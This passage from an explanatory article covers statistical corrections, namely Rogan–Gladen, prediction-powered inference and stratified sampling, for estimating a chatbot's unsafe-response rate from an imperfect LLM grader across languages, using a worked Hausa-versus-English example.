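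flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With the Hausa figures it gives

(0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.45 = 20%

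and with the English ones 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%, so it recovers both true rates.

The correction fails if the evaluator has measured the grader only in English and uses those error rates for Hausa. The sum is then 0.09 / 0.85, or 10.6%. That is further from the truth than the uncorrected 14%, and it looks more trustworthy because she has "corrected" it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives a formula for the damage that borrowed error rates do. When only the sensitivity differs, the bias is

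true rate × (real sensitivity − borrowed sensitivity) / (borrowed sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is 0.20 × (0.50 − 0.90) / 0.85, or −9.4 percentage points.

The uncorrected rate is also a poor measure of progress within one language. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With the Hausa error rates, the judge overstates true rates below about 9% and understates those above it. If the developer cut the true rate by three quarters, from 20% to 5%, the flagged rate would fall by only about half, from 14% to 7.25%.

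### When the correction becomes unstable

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J* and measures how well the grader separates unsafe answers from safe ones. It is 0.85 in English and 0.45 in Hausa, so dividing by it magnifies errors in the numerator more in Hausa. If the grader flags safe and unsafe answers at the same rate, *J* is zero. The formula then gives no answer because, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the verdicts carry no information about the true rate.

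A grader that flags nothing causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found about a fifth of the failure patterns in a commercial agent's conversations and reported a rate of 0% for one batch. The paper concludes that this zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. That is a little too strong if the judge's sensitivity on that batch is known. With a sensitivity of 0.2, no flags among 5,000 answers would limit the true rate to about 0.3%. But evaluators rarely know the sensitivity that well, and a judge with an average sensitivity of 0.2 may have a sensitivity of zero for a particular kind of harm.

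The evaluator has to estimate the error rates from her labels, which adds uncertainty of its own. Suppose Hausa speakers label a random 200 answers. They find 40 unsafe, of which the grader caught 20, and 160 safe, of which it flagged 8. The grader has also judged 5,000 other answers and flagged 14%. If *t* is the true rate and *f* the flagged rate, the formula that Lee and colleagues use for the variance of the corrected rate is

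[ *f*(1 − *f*)/5,000 + (1 − *t*)² × 0.95 × 0.05/160 + *t*² × 0.50 × 0.50/40 ] / *J*²

= (0.000024 + 0.000190 + 0.000250) / 0.2025 = 0.00229

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this variance, or 9.4 percentage points either side of 20%. More than half of the variance comes from the third term, because the sensitivity estimate uses only 40 unsafe answers.

An evaluator who mistakenly treated the measured error rates as exact would keep only the first term and report a margin of 2.1 points. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers four common ways to calculate the interval, and three of them assume that the error rates are known. The fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own, allows for the uncertainty but performs poorly. Lee and colleagues use a newer interval, which works better with small samples because it adds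 a few imaginary right and wrong verdicts to the counts.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method on a different task. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. On 164 pairs with reference labels, it had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and the researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. To estimate the margin of error, they repeatedly resampled the 82 papers at random instead of the individual pairs, because pairs from the same paper resemble each other. A safety evaluator who collects several answers to each prompt should resample whole prompts for the same reason, or the margin of error will be too narrow.

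If she has too few labels to estimate the sensitivity well, she can calculate the true rate for a range of sensitivities. With a flagged rate of 14%, a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity between 0.40 and 0.70, the true rate lies between about 14% and 26%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more formal version of this idea, using assumed limits on the judge's errors to constrain the estimate.

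### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen margin of 9.4 points is worse than the margin from the 200 labels alone. If the evaluator ignored the grader and reported that speakers found 40 of 200 answers unsafe, her margin would be 5.5 points.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine the two sources that makes better use of the labels. It doesn't need the sensitivity or the specificity. The evaluator takes the flagged rate on the 5,000 answers and then corrects it by the grader's average error on the labelled sample:

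estimate = flagged rate on the 5,000 − (flagged rate in the sample − unsafe rate in the sample)

They call the part in brackets the rectifier. Suppose speakers find 44 of the 200 answers unsafe (22%), while the grader flagged 31 of the same 200 (15.5%) and 14% of the full 5,000. The rectifier is 15.5% − 22% = −6.5 points, and subtracting it from 14% gives an estimate of 20.5%. This is lower than the speakers' 22% because the sample had a slightly higher share of flagged answers than the full set, which suggests that it also had a slightly higher share of unsafe ones.

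The estimate is right on average, however bad the grader is, provided that the labelled answers are a random sample of the same kind of answers as the rest. A bad grader only makes the estimate less precise. The idea is older than language models. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that, for an average, their estimator is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey sampling.

A later version, PPI++, lets the evaluator decide how much to rely on the grader:

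estimate = unsafe rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate on the 5,000 − flagged rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain version, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. She estimates the best λ from the labels. For the Hausa grader it is about 0.58, which gives 21.1% in the example above.

### How many labels a grader is worth

These formulas make it possible to say how many native labels transfer replaces. The measure is the number of randomly chosen labels that an evaluator without a grader would need for the same precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a different team from the one behind ConsistentGuard, give the variances. For 200 labels alone it is

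*t*(1 − *t*)/200 = 0.16/200 = 0.000800

For plain prediction-powered inference it is

*f*(1 − *f*)/5,000 + [*e* − (*t* − *f*)²]/200

where *e* is the share of all answers that the grader gets wrong. With a true rate of 20%, the weak Hausa grader has *f* = 0.14 and *e* = 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.14, so the variance is

0.1204/5,000 + (0.14 − 0.0036)/200 = 0.000706

An evaluator with no grader would need 0.16/0.000706, or 227, labels to do as well. If the grader were as accurate in Hausa as it is in English, *f* would be 0.22 and *e* would be 0.06, and the variance would be

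0.1716/5,000 + (0.06 − 0.0004)/200 = 0.000332

which is worth 482 labels. For the tuned version with the best λ, the variance is

[*t*(1 − *t*) − *c*²/(*f*(1 − *f*)) × 5,000/5,200]/200

where *c* is the covariance between the grader's verdicts and the speakers', equal to *t* × (sensitivity − *f*). This is 0.072 for the weak grader and 0.136 for the accurate one. The table adds the Rogan–Gladen results for comparison.

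| | Variance | Margin of error (points) | Worth this many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **200 labels, no grader** | 0.000800 | 5.5 | 200 |
| **Weak grader, Rogan–Gladen** | 0.002292 | 9.4 | 70 |
| **Weak grader, plain PPI** | 0.000706 | 5.2 | 227 |
| **Weak grader, tuned PPI** | 0.000593 | 4.8 | 270 |
| **Grader with English accuracy, Rogan–Gladen** | 0.000435 | 4.1 | 368 |
| **Grader with English accuracy, plain PPI** | 0.000332 | 3.6 | 482 |
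| **Grader with English accuracy, tuned PPI** | 0.000282 | 3.3 | 568 |

With the tuned version, the weak grader replaces 70 labels, which would cost $126 at the earlier price of $1.80 each. A grader with English accuracy replaces 368, which would cost about $660. Because the grader is less sensitive in Hausa than in English, the evaluator needs almost 300 more labels for the same precision.

Grading more answers automatically would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number, the weak grader and 200 human labels would give only the precision of 274 human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a rule for this limit. It uses prediction-powered inference to compare translation systems, and finds that the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between human and automatic scores. The scores in that paper are differences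 between two systems, but the same algebra applies to a single rate. The squared correlation is 0.27 for the weak grader and 0.67 for the accurate one. For a margin of 3 points, the evaluator would need 683 labels with no grader, about 500 with the weak one and about 223 with the accurate one.

She can estimate this correlation from her first 100 labels, before deciding how many more to buy. The example grader from the first section, with a kappa of 0.58, has a squared correlation of 0.34 and would save about a third of the labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for this kind of planning.

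The savings in labels shrink when unsafe answers are rare. At a true rate of 8%, tuned PPI with 250 labels and the weak grader is about as precise as 305 labels without the grader. Plain PPI is only as precise as about 205, so the evaluator would do better to use the 250 labels alone. These figures also assume samples large enough for the usual approximations, which is doubtful with only about 20 unsafe answers. If the grader caught 10 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 0.3 to 0.7.

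### Which correction to use

For binary verdicts, Chen and colleagues prove that tuned PPI has the smallest possible variance in large samples, followed by plain PPI and then Rogan–Gladen. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 votes, of which they kept only 10% as labels. Tuned PPI gave 90% intervals between 27 and 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were between 76 and 96 points wide, which is nearly useless on a scale from 0 to 100. In some cases, intervals around the uncorrected rates never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits of the data.

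Lee and colleagues nonetheless prefer Rogan–Gladen, because it can survive a change in the true rate. Imagine that the developer releases a new version of the chatbot with a true Hausa rate of 10%, and the evaluator reuses her old labels. If the grader's error rates are the same as before, it flags 9.5% of the new answers. Rogan–Gladen gives

(0.095 − 0.05) / 0.45 = 10%

which is correct. Plain PPI adds the old rectifier of 6 points and gives 15.5%. It is wrong because the grader's average error depends on how many unsafe answers there are to miss.

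However, their own results don't make Rogan–Gladen look efficient compared with using the same number of human labels and no judge. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. An evaluator with fresh, random labels from the answers she is reporting on should use tuned PPI. Rogan–Gladen makes sense only when she has to reuse labels and has good reason to think the error rates haven't changed.

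### Choosing which answers to label

So far the labelled answers have been a simple random sample. The evaluator could instead sample by the grader's verdict, labelling some of the answers it flagged and some of those it passed. In the Hausa example, the grader flags 700 of the 5,000 answers and passes the other 4,300, and each group contains 500 unsafe answers.

If speakers label 100 answers from each group, they should find about 71 unsafe among the flagged ones and 12 among the others. The raw total, 83 of 200, is 41.5%, which is about double the true rate. She has to weight each group by its share of all answers:

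0.14 × 0.71 + 0.86 × 0.12 ≈ 20%

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) shows the size of this effect on real data. Its sample of 3,000 translations from Pali deliberately included many that looked risky, and 18.1% of them contained errors. Weighting brought the estimate for the full collection of 46,479 down to 12.2%. (A panel of language models supplied those labels, so the 12.2% may itself need correcting.)

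The same weights apply to the grader's error rates. Without them, the evaluator would calculate a sensitivity of 71/83, or 0.86, for a grader that catches half of the unsafe answers. She would also calculate a specificity of 0.75 instead of 0.95, and the Rogan–Gladen formula would then give an estimate of −18% for the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a subtler form of this problem. If the riskiest content is also the hardest to judge, error rates from a conveniently available labelled set will be wrong for the full collection, and so will any correction based on them.

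With the weak grader, an equal split between flagged and passed answers is no more precise than 200 random labels. Each labelled answer that passed represents 43 answers, while each flagged one represents 7, so most of the uncertainty comes from the group that passed. The best split, about 37 flagged answers and 163 that passed, is as precise as about 275 random labels, which is barely better than tuned PPI with a random sample. With the more accurate grader, an equal split is as precise as about 650 random labels, compared with 568 for tuned PPI, so sampling by verdict is more useful when the grader is good.

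Whatever the split, speakers need to read some of the answers that passed. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a correction that works however biased the machine labels are, provided the researcher knows each item's chance of being selected for human labelling and no item's chance is close to zero. If speakers read only flagged answers, they can remove the false alarms, but the count will still leave out the 500 unsafe answers that passed.

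### When the speakers disagree or miss things

All of these corrections treat the speakers' verdicts as the truth. Lee and colleagues say so explicitly, and assume that annotators either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. The choice of procedure can matter more than the sampling error. Suppose two speakers read 200 answers. They agree that 30 are unsafe and 150 are safe, and disagree on the other 20. The unsafe-response rate is 15% if an answer counts as unsafe only when both say so, and 25% if one is enough. If a third speaker settled the disagreements, the rate would fall somewhere in between.

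Researchers handle disagreement between annotators differently. For *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in chatbot answers, 44 native speakers in four countries marked errors and checked candidates, and an error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed. The researchers describe the result as conservative. Tasawong and colleagues instead counted disputed responses as harmful. Either rule is defensible, but using one for Hausa and the other for English would itself create a gap between the two languages.

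Two speakers can also agree and both be wrong, particularly when they overlook something in a long answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) measured this in a different task, labelling what multilingual texts reveal about the speaker. Annotators of more than 10,000 items were usually right when they applied a label (precision above 0.9 for eight of nine labels), but they often missed about half the cases where a label applied (recall around 0.5). This probably exaggerates how much they missed, because the researchers rechecked only items where people and the model had disagreed. Still, if Hausa readers catch 80% of unsafe answers and raise no false alarms, they will measure a true rate of 20% as 16%, and no statistical correction based on their labels will recover the true rate.

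It helps to have an expert reread the answers that the grader flagged and the speakers passed. The speakers should give their own verdicts before they see the grader's, as in *WhoSaidIt*. If the expert changes any labels, the expert should also reread some of the answers on which the grader and speakers agreed. Otherwise, the evaluator will correct the speakers' mistakes only where they made the grader appear wrong.

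### Why one chatbot's error rates may not fit another's

A grader's sensitivity depends on what the unsafe answers look like. It may flag blunt instructions from one chatbot but pass the same instructions from another that surrounds them with warnings. In the safety institutes' test in Japanese, the grader caught 51% of the unacceptable answers from one chatbot and 37% of those from the other. Using the 51% figure to correct the second chatbot's unsafe-response rate would give 5.4%, but the annotators found 7.5%. The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance, since the second chatbot gave only 30 unacceptable answers, but the evaluator can't assume that it is.

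Fiedler found a much clearer case in English. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, and Mistral Large judged whether their reasoning led to the correct answer. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the judge's error rates on Qwen for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

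Tuned PPI with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) excluded the true value. The task may partly explain this error, because the judge saw the reasoning without the final answer and could reasonably reject poor reasoning that happened to end in the right choice. Safety verdicts may be more stable from one chatbot to another than these were.

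Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference with a margin of error. A large difference is a strong warning against sharing error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On maths questions, for example, the difference in *J* was small enough to be due to chance, and the two models were almost equally accurate. Correcting both with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

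The same risk applies to successive versions of one chatbot. Safety training may remove the blunt unsafe answers first and leave the subtle ones. If the new version's true rate is 10% but the grader's sensitivity has fallen from 0.50 to 0.30, the grader flags 7.5% of answers, and correcting with the old error rates gives 5.6%. The evaluator would report a fall of 14.4 percentage points, from 20% to 5.6%, when the real fall was 10 points, so she needs a new checking set for each release.

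### Corrections in several languages

Research on correcting judges has so far rarely examined differences between languages. Lee and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Fiedler run their tests on Chatbot Arena votes, exam questions and simulations, and don't report error rates by language. Chen and colleagues list the move to new cultural or geographic settings as future work. Gao and colleagues use translation data, but to compare translation systems, not to measure how a judge's errors vary by language.

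Evidence suggests that a judge trained on English is less useful in other languages. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), such a judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.84 in English, 0.77 in Spanish and 0.59 in Basque. If the reference scores can stand in for human ones, the rule from Gao and colleagues implies that using the judge would save about 70% of the labels in English but only 34% in Basque. Training the same model on all three languages raised the Basque correlation to 0.76, as did training Latxa, a model adapted to Basque, only on English. An evaluator who can choose the base model may therefore save more labels by finding one trained on more Hausa than by refining the statistics.

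*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a calibration that needs no labels, based on double-centring, which normally means subtracting the row and column averages from each score in a table. This could help to rank chatbots within a language if a judge is uniformly harsh there. But it can't supply an unsafe-response rate, because a low average in Hausa might mean that the judge is harsh or that the chatbots are less safe, and subtracting the average removes both effects.

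### What the evaluator should disclose

Fiedler's checklist for reports asks for the correction method, the design of the labelled sample, the judge's error rates and a statement of what the margin of error covers. For a multilingual safety evaluation, the evaluator should publish the following for each language:

- the flagged rate and the corrected rate, with the name of the correction
- the four counts behind the error rates: unsafe answers caught and missed, and safe answers flagged and passed
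- which chatbot version, language and prompts the labelled answers came from, and whether any error rates are borrowed from elsewhere
- how she chose the answers to label, with the weights if she sampled by verdict
- how many speakers read each answer, how often they disagreed, and what the rate would be under a stricter and a looser rule
- whether the margin of error includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates, and whether it allows for several answers to one prompt

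In the Hausa example, the grader flagged 700 of 5,000 answers (14%). Two Hausa speakers labelled another 200 answers, chosen at random, and a third settled their disagreements. They found 40 unsafe answers, of which the grader had flagged 20, and 160 safe ones, of which it had flagged 8. Tuned PPI gives an unsafe-response rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 25%, for this version of the chatbot and this set of prompts. With 200 English labels, the rate for English is 10%, with an interval from 7% to 13%. The 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so the evaluator can say with some confidence that the chatbot is less safe in Hausa, although the grader flagged almost the same share of answers in both languages.

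If the error rates are poor or unstable, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of searching for the correction that gives the most convenient number. An evaluator with no Hausa labels can publish the 14%, but she should call it a flagged rate and say that nobody has measured the grader's errors in Hausa.
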